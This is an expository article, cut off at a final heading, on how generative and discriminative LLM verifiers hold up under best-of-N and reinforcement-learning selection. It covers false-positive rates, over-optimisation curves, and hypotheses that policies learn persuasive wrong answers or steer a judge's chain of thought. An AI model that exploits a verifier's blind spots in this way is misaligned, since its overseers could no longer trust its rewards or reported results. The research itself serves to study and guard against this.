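# Robustness of generative and discriminative verifiers under selection pressure

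## What the two kinds of verifier are and what selection does

In research on large language models, a verifier is a model that judges how good or correct a candidate answer is. A language model that fails at a problem on one attempt may solve it on another, so developers often let it make many attempts and have a verifier pick one. They also use verifiers in training, where the verifier's score acts as a reward and the model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce answers that score well. Verifiers come in two main kinds. A discriminative verifier returns only a number. A generative verifier is a language model whose judgment comes from the text it writes or from the probabilities it gives to words such as "Yes" and "No". Many first write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that leads to the verdict.

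Keeping or rewarding the answers that a verifier scores highest puts the verifier under selection pressure. This selection favours good answers, but it also favours bad answers that the verifier overrates. Experiments on which kind of verifier is more robust have given conflicting results, partly because researchers use "generative" and "discriminative" to mean different things.

### One wrong solution, two scores

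*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Tim pays 60 dollars a month for cable and wants to switch to streaming. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off if he bundles them. How much does Tim save? The candidate solution calculates the bundle price as 80% of 10 dollars, or 8 dollars, then adds Netflix and gives a saving of 42 dollars. This overlooks the word "each". The bundle costs 16 dollars, so streaming costs 26 dollars in total and Tim saves 34.

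Both verifiers in the example receive the problem and the candidate solution, but not the correct answer. The discriminative verifier processes the text once and returns 0.999, near certainty that the solution is correct. The reasoning verifier writes out its own version of each step, calculates 16 dollars for the bundle, marks the candidate's 8 dollars as incorrect and ends with "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes" averaged over many such chains of thought, normally 32, and is 0.0015 here. With 32 chains, an average that low means no chain gave "Yes" a probability above about 5%.

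A third design, the direct-answer verifier, is between these two. It takes in the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and its score is the probability that the next token (a word or piece of a word) is "Yes". It writes no reasoning. According to Zhang and colleagues, it too missed subtle errors of this sort that the reasoning verifier caught.

Other examples from the same paper are less clear-cut. On a wrong solution to a problem about the equation of a line, the discriminative verifier gave a score of 0.827 and the reasoning verifier gave 0.438, which suggests uncertainty more than rejection. In a puzzle about two people's ages, the reasoning verifier correctly answered "No", but its chain of thought approved the faulty equation and placed the error in the last line. It had worked out the correct age separately and found a mismatch. A correct verdict therefore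 does not prove that the reasoning checked the candidate's argument.

### Where the scores come from

A language model ordinarily ends in a layer that gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. To build a discriminative verifier in the strict sense, developers usually swap that layer for one with a single output, the scalar head, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Zhang and colleagues get the same effect by reading off the logit $z$ of one special token. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a score $r(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 for a solution $y$ to a problem $x$. Where the training data label each solution as correct ($y^+$) or incorrect ($y^-$), training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

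$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log r(x,y^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-r(x,y^-))\big]$$

This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A score of 0.999 for a wrong solution contributes about 6.9, ten times the 0.69 from an undecided score of 0.5.

Many tasks, such as writing a story, have no correct answer to label. Developers then collect pairs in which a person or a model preferred one answer, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the usual treatment, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_w$ is $e^{r(x,y_w)}/(e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)})$. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences is the same as minimising

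$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ can be any real number. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the standard construction, a linear predictor on top of the language model's final layer. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt doesn't change it. Such a verifier can rank answers to one question without indicating whether any of them is good.

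The direct-answer verifier keeps its original vocabulary layer. Its score is $p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$, where $I$ is the question about correctness, and training raises the log-probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones. Once the model puts nearly all its probability on those two words, $p(\text{No})$ is close to $1-p(\text{Yes})$ and the loss is almost the binary cross-entropy above, so this part of its training closely resembles the scalar verifier's. The direct-answer verifier can still generate text, and Zhang and colleagues use this ability by mixing examples of correct solutions into its training.

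For the reasoning verifier, the model samples $K$ chains of thought $v^{(1)},\dots,v^{(K)}$ and averages the verdicts:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p\big(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(i)}, I\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, though it averages probabilities rather than counting votes. For training, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro write example chains with access to a reference solution, and kept those that reached the right verdict. The trained verifier doesn't need the reference. If it produces a bad chain, sampling again can correct the error. Resampling doesn't help a scalar verifier because, as *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) points out, it returns the same number each time it is run on the same input.

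### Four differences behind two labels

"Generative versus discriminative" sounds like one contrast, but verifiers differ in at least four ways that affect how they fail.

The labels "generative" and "discriminative" literally describe a verifier's output format, but researchers apply them differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues place the verifier from the cable example in an intermediate class because it writes text but ends with a numerical score. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates verifiers built on reasoning models from other generative verifiers.

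A language model can answer "Yes" or "No" with or without a chain of thought, so whether the verifier reasons first is a separate question.

A verifier's task depends on whether it has a reference answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *xVerify* to extract the final answer from a long response and decide whether it matches an answer key, for instance whether "one hundred" and "100" are the same. A reference-free verifier must judge whether a solution is right from the problem and the solution alone, so a fluent argument for a wrong answer can mislead it far more easily.

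Finally, a verifier can score one candidate at a time or compare several. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested both methods with nearly everything else held constant, including the model and output type. They used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to choose among 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems. Scoring solutions one at a time led to the right answer on 69.1% of problems, and comparing up to 16 at once on 72.1%, a modest gain of about eight problems. Comparing more candidates at once also takes fewer model calls. A knockout among 64 candidates takes 63 calls when each compares two candidates and five when each compares up to 16.

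Much of the evidence on robustness comes from studies that vary the second difference, reasoning, but keep the output format the same. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, use the words "discriminative" and "generative", but their discriminative verifier is xVerify, which they classify that way because it "outputs direct judgments". Chen and colleagues made xVerify by fine-tuning ordinary language models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and they describe no scalar head, so in the terms used here it is a direct-answer verifier. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compare reasoning and non-reasoning judges, both from the Qwen3 family of open models and both producing text. So do Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*.

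| Study | What the verifiers return | Reasoning | Reference answer | Candidates per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Scalar score, or probability of "Yes" | With and without | No | One |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | Scalar score, or written verdict | In the written verdicts only | No | One, or up to 16 |
| Huang and colleagues | Written verdict | With and without | Yes | One |
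| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Written score from 0 to 9, or a preference | With and without | No | One; two in a further test |
| Raychev and colleagues | Written preference, A or B | With and without | No | Two |

Even studies that compare reasoning judges with direct-answer judges rarely vary only the reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges to imitate the thinking of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the reference evaluator whose scores were treated as the truth. The non-reasoning judges learned only from its final scores. Raychev and colleagues trained direct-answer judges on labelled verdicts and reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that this compares two training recipes and does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

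More papers study scalar heads alone than compare them directly with generative verifiers. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open scalar models on pairs of responses, one good and one designed to exploit the scorer. On average, the models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs, depending on the model. *GRAM* (2025) compares the two kinds of verifier directly. The discriminative model did better on test data that resembled its training data, and the generative model did better on data that did not. If that pattern is general, it matters a great deal for selection, which tends to move candidates away from the training data.

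### Weak and strong selection

Best-of-N is the weaker form of selection. A model with fixed weights samples $N$ candidates, the verifier scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The verifier can only choose among answers that the model would have produced anyway. Suppose that once in 10,000 attempts, the model gives an odd answer that the verifier overrates. A batch of 64 will include that answer about 0.6% of the time, and the other batches will be unaffected by it.

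Reinforcement learning removes this protection. The policy produces answers, the verifier scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. Liu, Yu and colleagues use a method called GRPO. Their policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. Raychev and colleagues use online DPO, in which the policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and the update shifts probability towards the winner. Because each update changes the policy that writes the next answers, an odd answer that was rare at first can become common over hundreds of rounds, provided it appears once and scores well. A rise in the verifier's score without a matching rise in true quality is called over-optimisation, and it occurs under both forms of selection. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025)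 reprints curves by Gao and colleagues that show this.

Accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead because it is an average over the candidates in that set, whereas selection gives the verifier a different population of candidates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the resulting reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well a verifier predicts preferences on answers like those it trained on and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers.

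The gap can appear even when none of the answers are new. A verifier that accepts one wrong solution in a hundred judges 99% of the wrong solutions in a test set correctly. But if a model makes 64 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them is $1-0.99^{64}$, or about 47%. When that happens, best-of-N ranks an accepted wrong answer first. It is therefore useful to track the false-positive rate (the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts) separately from the true-positive rate (the share of correct candidates that it accepts), as Zhou (2026) does in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Both rates can change as selection proceeds.

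The mismatch shows up in practice. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a verifier to be more accurate also made it easier to exploit in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuned reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator to a similar degree but trained very different policies. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but direct-answer judges usually trained better writing models.

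### Two hypotheses

Two accounts of what reasoning does under selection compete in this literature.

The content-checking hypothesis is that reasoning makes a verifier robust by tying its verdict to the substance of the solution. A scalar verifier may respond to features that usually accompany correct solutions, such as tidy arithmetic and a clear final line, and a policy can learn to produce those features in incorrect solutions. In the cable example, a verifier that works out the price of the bundle itself is harder to exploit this way. A wrong answer would get past it only on a problem that the verifier also gets wrong, and such problems should become rarer as verifiers improve.

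The persuasion hypothesis holds that reasoning changes which wrong answers a verifier accepts more than how many. The verifier reads the candidate before and while it reasons, so a well-argued wrong solution can lead it to make the same mistake. Zhou argues that a reference-free judge that looks at a candidate "scores plausibility, not correctness", and that training against it makes a policy's errors more convincing. Huang and colleagues propose a related mechanism in which the chain of thought is itself open to attack, because text in the candidate can steer the reasoning and so change the verdict. A direct-answer verifier generates no intermediate text that could be steered this way.

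The two accounts lead to the same predictions on many easy cases, so distinguishing them requires testing fluent wrong solutions under strong selection. If reasoning checks content, the false-positive rate on these solutions should stay low as the policy trains. If reasoning mainly shifts the failure elsewhere, that rate should rise even while the verifier still rejects nonsense. A mixed outcome is also possible, in which reasoning removes most errors but leaves some that are unusually persuasive. Both accounts depend on the assumption that a verifier that reasons will at least reject empty or irrelevant answers, which also needs testing.

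## How selection concentrates a verifier's errors

Both hypotheses make predictions about a verifier's false-positive rate. How much harm a given rate causes depends on how hard the problem is, how many attempts the model makes, and how the system chooses among the answers that score well. Simple probability shows why, as attempts increase, accuracy levels off in some systems and falls in others.

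### Submitting a random accepted answer

Suppose a model makes $N$ independent attempts at a problem, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier rejects every attempt, the system submits nothing and fails. Let $p$ be the model's solve rate, $t$ the verifier's true-positive rate and $f$ its false-positive rate. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability $a = tp$. It is accepted, correct or not, with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$.

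The verifier accepts at least one of the $N$ attempts with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Because the system then chooses at random, the answer it submits is a typical accepted answer, and a fraction $a/s$ of those are correct. The probability of success is therefore

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big)$$

Iyengar (2026) proves this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, along with a more general version for attempts drawn from several models. Extra attempts push the second factor towards 1 but don't change the first, so $a/s$ is a ceiling.

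| Solve rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Success, 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 100 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 18% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% | 18% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 0.9% | 12% | 30% | 31% |

The last two rows describe the same verifier, with a 2% false-positive rate, on an easier and a harder problem. On the easier problem, the model writes four wrong answers for every correct one, and the verifier accepts few of them. On the harder problem, the model writes 99 wrong answers for every correct one. The verifier accepts about two of those 99 and accepts the correct answer only 90% of the time, so most of the answers it accepts are wrong. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% to bring the ceiling back to 92%.

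In terms of odds, the ceiling is

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The verifier contributes only the ratio $t/f$, which can be small in practice. Iyengar pooled the verdicts of eight language-model judges on solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. One judge's acceptance therefore less than doubles the odds that a solution is correct, and asking more judges helps little when most of them accept the same wrong solutions.

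Under this rule, accuracy levels off but can't fall, because once the verifier has accepted one answer, further attempts only add accepted answers of the same average quality.

With few attempts, the true-positive rate matters more. In Iyengar's example from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a language model judged an agent's proposed fixes. When the agent made one attempt, submitting it unchecked solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if the judge's score reached 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. As attempts increased, stricter thresholds became worthwhile. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates the quantities in the formula from a small labelled sample, then divides a computing budget between attempts and checks. On new tasks, its best variants came within 0.8 percentage points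 of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

### When the easy problems run out

The formula for a single problem leaves out a difficulty that arises when a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies this difficulty with two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task's original unit tests serve as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determines what counts as correct. Unit tests are neither generative nor discriminative verifiers, but they too accept wrong answers. For example, they accepted a program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to integers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only integers.

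Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. This limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't match it, however many attempts it makes.

They also gave each correct submission a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, since a hidden bug can do more harm than a working program does good. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they deducted nothing for making attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

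This happens because easy tasks produce an accepted answer early, which leaves the hard tasks, where accepted answers are more often wrong. On a hypothetical benchmark split evenly between the two problem types in the last two rows of the table, a system that makes one attempt per problem submits an answer to only 11% of problems, and 84% of those answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, it submits an answer to every problem, and 62% are correct. Accuracy over the whole benchmark rises from 9% to 62%, while accuracy among submitted answers falls from 84% to 62%. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts is three.

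The term "false-positive rate" can refer to two different measures here. Stroebl and colleagues compare models by the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Iyengar used the same data to measure the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is higher for stronger models and ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. To see how both can be true, suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time, a weak one is right 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two rates, 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

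A verifier's false-positive rate depends on which model wrote the wrong answers, and better models write wrong answers that are harder to catch. For verifiers that output a score, some of this effect comes from using the same threshold for every model's answers. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models (verifiers trained to score answers) passed more of a 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers than an 8-billion-parameter model's at the same threshold. When Iyengar instead set the threshold separately for each answer-writing model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers.

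### Submitting the highest-scoring answer

Under best-of-N, accuracy can fall.

Suppose that a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, and that another 1% of attempts are wrong answers that the verifier scores above everything else. Apart from these, the verifier is perfect, and every correct answer outscores every remaining wrong one. The chance that a pool of $N$ attempts contains at least one of the overrated answers is $1-0.99^N$, which is 15% for 16 attempts and 63% for 100. Whenever a pool contains one, best-of-N submits it. The system succeeds only if the pool has no overrated answer and at least one correct answer, which happens with probability

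$$0.99^N - 0.79^N$$

This rises from 20% with one attempt to 83% with 14, then falls to 37% with 100 and eventually to zero.

The same verifier does much better with the random rule. A threshold that accepts every correct answer also accepts the overrated ones, which are 1.25% of the wrong answers, so the ceiling is 95%. Random choice submits overrated answers in proportion to how common they are among accepted answers, whereas best-of-N submits one whenever any appear.

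Iyengar proves that as $N$ grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct answers among candidates at the very top of the score range. This share can be higher or lower than the average among accepted answers. On MATH-500, choosing the answer that Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, scored highest gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method gave about 43%, worse than a single call to one judge.

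### The first measured curves

The standard measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference evaluator. They trained smaller verifiers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then selected answers with the small verifiers and scored those answers with the large model.

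To measure how hard they were selecting, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's original distribution. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by the verifier's score and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Ordinary samples are spread evenly over $u$, while the best of $N$ has density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is therefore

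$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This grows slowly. It is 1.8 for 16 attempts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, Gao and colleagues found that the following curves fitted the reference evaluator's score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

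The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the verifier. In both curves, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes the loss that eventually overtakes it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to 1,000 attempts, correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

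Larger verifiers had smaller values of $\beta$ for best-of-N, so they were more robust to selection. More training data also helped, although verifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal selection pressure across the two methods.

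Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall in true quality came mostly from answers unlike those in the verifier's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the verifier may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise would not cause the fall if a verifier's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores would partly select for high noise, so the selected answers would be worse than their scores suggest, but a higher score would still mean higher expected quality.

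All the verifiers in these experiments had scalar heads, so the curves can't show whether generative verifiers do better. The reference evaluator was the same type of model and may have shared some of the smaller verifiers' mistakes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how much selection is useful for a given amount of training data. Their reference evaluator had 70 billion parameters, and their verifiers, again with scalar heads, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, D)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $D$ is the divergence allowed. Once $D$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, stronger selection brings no further gain and may do harm. Since the divergence of best-of-N is about $\log N - 1$, the useful number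 of attempts $N$ grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

### What decides whether accuracy falls

Recent theory identifies a simpler cause of falling accuracy, which needs no unfamiliar answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. With few attempts the means matter most, and with many attempts the standard deviations do. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first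 rises and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at about $N^\star$ attempts, where

$$\log N^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

The crossover point is very sensitive to the inputs. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, it comes at about 7 attempts if the means differ by 1, and at about 3,000 if they differ by 2. The argument differs from the noise model that Gao and colleagues ruled out because here the noise is larger for wrong answers.

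Yano and colleagues checked for this pattern with six open reward models, scoring 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and wrong answers often had the larger variance. They also tested a remedy that estimates the crossover from the scores alone and stops sampling there. With the reward model most prone to this pattern, the remedy beat ordinary best-of-N where accuracy was falling, but did not improve accuracy where more attempts were still helping.

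Even a verifier that usually ranks correct answers above wrong ones can select a wrong answer when there are enough attempts, because random scatter in its scores can put a wrong answer on top. *UniScale* (2026) reports that its verifier would rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 81% of the time. It attributes the scores of wrong answers to random scatter rather than a systematic tendency to score them highly, and concludes that the verifier is reliable for selection. The 81% figure does imply that selecting from two attempts is better than taking one, but it doesn't establish that selection stays reliable over many attempts.

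Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, describe the same problem with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the acceptance threshold changes. At the strictest thresholds, near the start of the curve, the verifier accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at zero with slope $m$, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

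$$\frac{mp}{mp + (1-p)}$$

This is the earlier ceiling with $m$ in place of $t/f$. In the example with the overrated answers, the strictest thresholds accept only those answers, so the slope and the limit are both zero.

With few attempts, accuracy depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the verifier accepts nearly everything. Dorner and colleagues prove that results with few attempts are therefore compatible with almost any accuracy with many, including zero and 100%. In their experiments, verifiers that performed similarly with a few attempts diverged as the number of attempts grew.

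Rare failures make this hard to test. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how many answers an evaluator must generate to be confident in a best-of-N curve. To measure accuracy at 64 attempts to within about three percentage points, the evaluator must rule out top-scoring answers that appear only once in about 680 attempts, because even these could move the result by more than six points. A sample of 200 answers would miss them about three-quarters of the time. However, few users may need as many as 64 attempts, since across 185 sets of scored answers, the typical curve was within about three points of its best value by ten attempts.

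*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) treats selection as moving probability from the model's original answers to correct ones, under a limit on how far the distribution may move. It measures the gap between each method's result and the best possible result under that limit. When the limit is tight, relaxing it widens the gap, because the best possible result improves faster than the result with an imperfect verifier. Relaxing it further can narrow the gap if the verifier is accurate enough, and after that the gap stays constant.

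They summarise a verifier by Youden's index, $t - f$. When the limit is loose, their result for resampling until the verifier accepts an answer reduces to the ceiling $a/s$. However, verifiers with the same index can have very different ceilings. On a problem with a 20% solve rate, the ceiling is 69% for a verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, but 100% for one with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0$. When attempts are plentiful, accepting a few wrong answers reduces accuracy much more than rejecting a few correct ones.

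### The false positives that selection can reach

Robustness therefore depends on the false-positive rate among the wrong answers that selection can reach. A verifier with a lower average false-positive rate on a fixed test set can still be less robust than another.

Suppose a policy can't yet solve a problem, so all its attempts are wrong. Verifier A accepts 5% of every kind of wrong answer. Verifier B accepts 80% of one persuasive kind, which makes up 1% of attempts, and 1% of everything else. B's average false-positive rate is 1.8%, so it looks almost three times as good as A on a test set. But persuasive answers make up 45% of the answers B accepts. If developers train the policy to reproduce that mix, B's false-positive rate rises to 36%, and after a second round it reaches 79%. Under the same training, A's rate stays at 5%. The important quantity for each kind of wrong answer is how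 often it appears multiplied by how often the verifier accepts it, and experiments have found that this product predicts which flaw a policy exploits.

Best-of-N can't make persuasive answers more common in this way, but it can still select them if they score highest. A scalar verifier gives almost every candidate a different score, so best-of-N always picks from the extreme top of the range. A generative verifier that answers only "Yes" or "No" leaves many candidates tied, and if the system chooses among them at random, accuracy levels off at $a/s$ instead of falling. The ties provide this protection, not the reasoning. It mostly disappears when developers average the probability of "Yes" over many chains of thought, as Zhang and colleagues did, because few candidates then have the same score.

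Generative verifiers are also sensitive to the threshold for accepting an answer. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for writing olympiad proofs that accepts a proof only if two versions of a model approve it in all 16 judgments. In an audit of 300 proofs, requiring 14 approvals instead of 16 raised the share of wrong proofs that were accepted from about 1% to 17%. On a problem with a 1% solve rate and a verifier with a 90% true-positive rate, that change would lower the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 48% to about 5%. Accepting a wrong proof also ends the system's search, whereas a correct proof that is rejected usually remains available for later rounds.

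Reasoning can improve a verifier's ratio of true to false positives by catching mistakes like the one in the cable problem. Whether the improvement survives training depends on which mistakes the verifier still misses. If the content-checking hypothesis is right, the missed mistakes are scattered across problems that the verifier itself finds hard, so a policy can't learn a general trick from them, much as with verifier A. If the persuasion hypothesis is right, they share a style that a policy can learn, and a reasoning verifier is closer to verifier B. The effect of a scalar verifier's preference for long or tidy answers also depends on whether the resulting errors are scattered or share a learnable feature.

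## Best-of-N results on ordinary candidates

The mildest test of a verifier under selection uses candidates from a model that was never trained against it. The wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, and any that outscore the correct answers do so by accident.

### Where a scalar verifier stopped helping

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the GSM8K problems and a scalar verifier for them. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. A second model, normally of the same size, learned to predict those labels. At test time it scored 100 new solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter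 model that made one attempt at each problem.

The 6-billion-parameter system improved up to about 400 candidates per problem, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a longer search eventually turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Their setup didn't deliberately produce such solutions, though, and the decline also fits Yano and colleagues' explanation that the scores of wrong answers vary more. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions helped. The best number of solutions to include was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

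Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier often relies on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking solutions thoroughly. If the content-checking hypothesis is right, reasoning should fix this weakness.

### How much reasoning added

Zhang and colleagues reported that Best-of-N selection with their reasoning verifier raised accuracy from 5% to 45.3% on two word puzzles (joining the last letters of words and sorting words), from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, and from 28% to 44.6% on the MATH competition problems. The lower figure in each pair is the generator's accuracy on a single attempt, so the gains come from both having many candidates and reasoning about them.

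Their results on mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, separate the two. Both verifiers trained only on grade-school problems.

| Subject | One attempt | Scalar verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

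In abstract algebra, the scalar verifier alone accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained. Reasoning adds the other 3.5 points, and it adds more as the questions become less like the training problems.

Zhang and colleagues trained the reasoning verifier by ordinary next-token prediction, on two kinds of text at once:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{chains of thought with verdicts}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{correct solutions})$$

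Here $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual loss for imitating a text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correct solutions. Including some correct solutions improved verification on every task, but including too many made it worse. For the word puzzles, a program wrote the training chains, so they contained no mistakes, and the resulting verifier selected almost as well as a perfect one. The direct-answer verifier did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, so the larger gains came from the reasoning rather than the new output format.

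In these experiments, reasoning helped the verifier select better from a small pool of candidates. On MATH, the reasoning verifier needed only five candidates to match the scalar verifier's result with 32. The experiments can't show whether reasoning prevents the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw, because Zhang and colleagues selected from 32 candidates on MATH and college mathematics, and Cobbe's scalar verifier was still improving at that number.

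That advantage shrank when they combined the verifiers with a vote. A plain majority vote submits the most common final answer and uses no verifier. In a weighted vote, each solution $i$ supports its final answer $a_i$ with its score $r_i$, and the system submits

$$a^\star = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r_i$$

When verifier scores between 0 and 1 are summed for each answer, one overrated solution can add at most 1 to its answer's total, so it rarely wins alone. This voting rule made up for part of the scalar verifier's weakness. To match the reasoning verifier's accuracy, the scalar verifier needed 2.5 times as many candidates under voting, compared with 6.4 times as many under best-of-N.

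Results with larger pools support the same conclusion. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and used it to score solutions to AIME 2025, a difficult school competition. With 32 candidates, best-of-N solved 60.8% of the problems, a majority vote 66.6%, and a weighted vote 68.8%. As the number of candidates rose towards 128, best-of-N levelled off and even fell, while the weighted vote kept improving.

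Toshniwal and colleagues also tested a scalar verifier with 72 billion parameters on the competition problems from their GenSelect test. With 64 solutions per problem, it reached 66.8% accuracy, below the 68.4% from majority voting. They attribute this to a mismatch between its training data and the solutions it scored. The reasoning model that scored solutions one at a time solved only about two more problems than majority voting. At least one of the 64 solutions was correct on 85.2% of the problems, so neither kind of verifier achieved most of the possible improvement.

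### Other subjects and step-by-step checking

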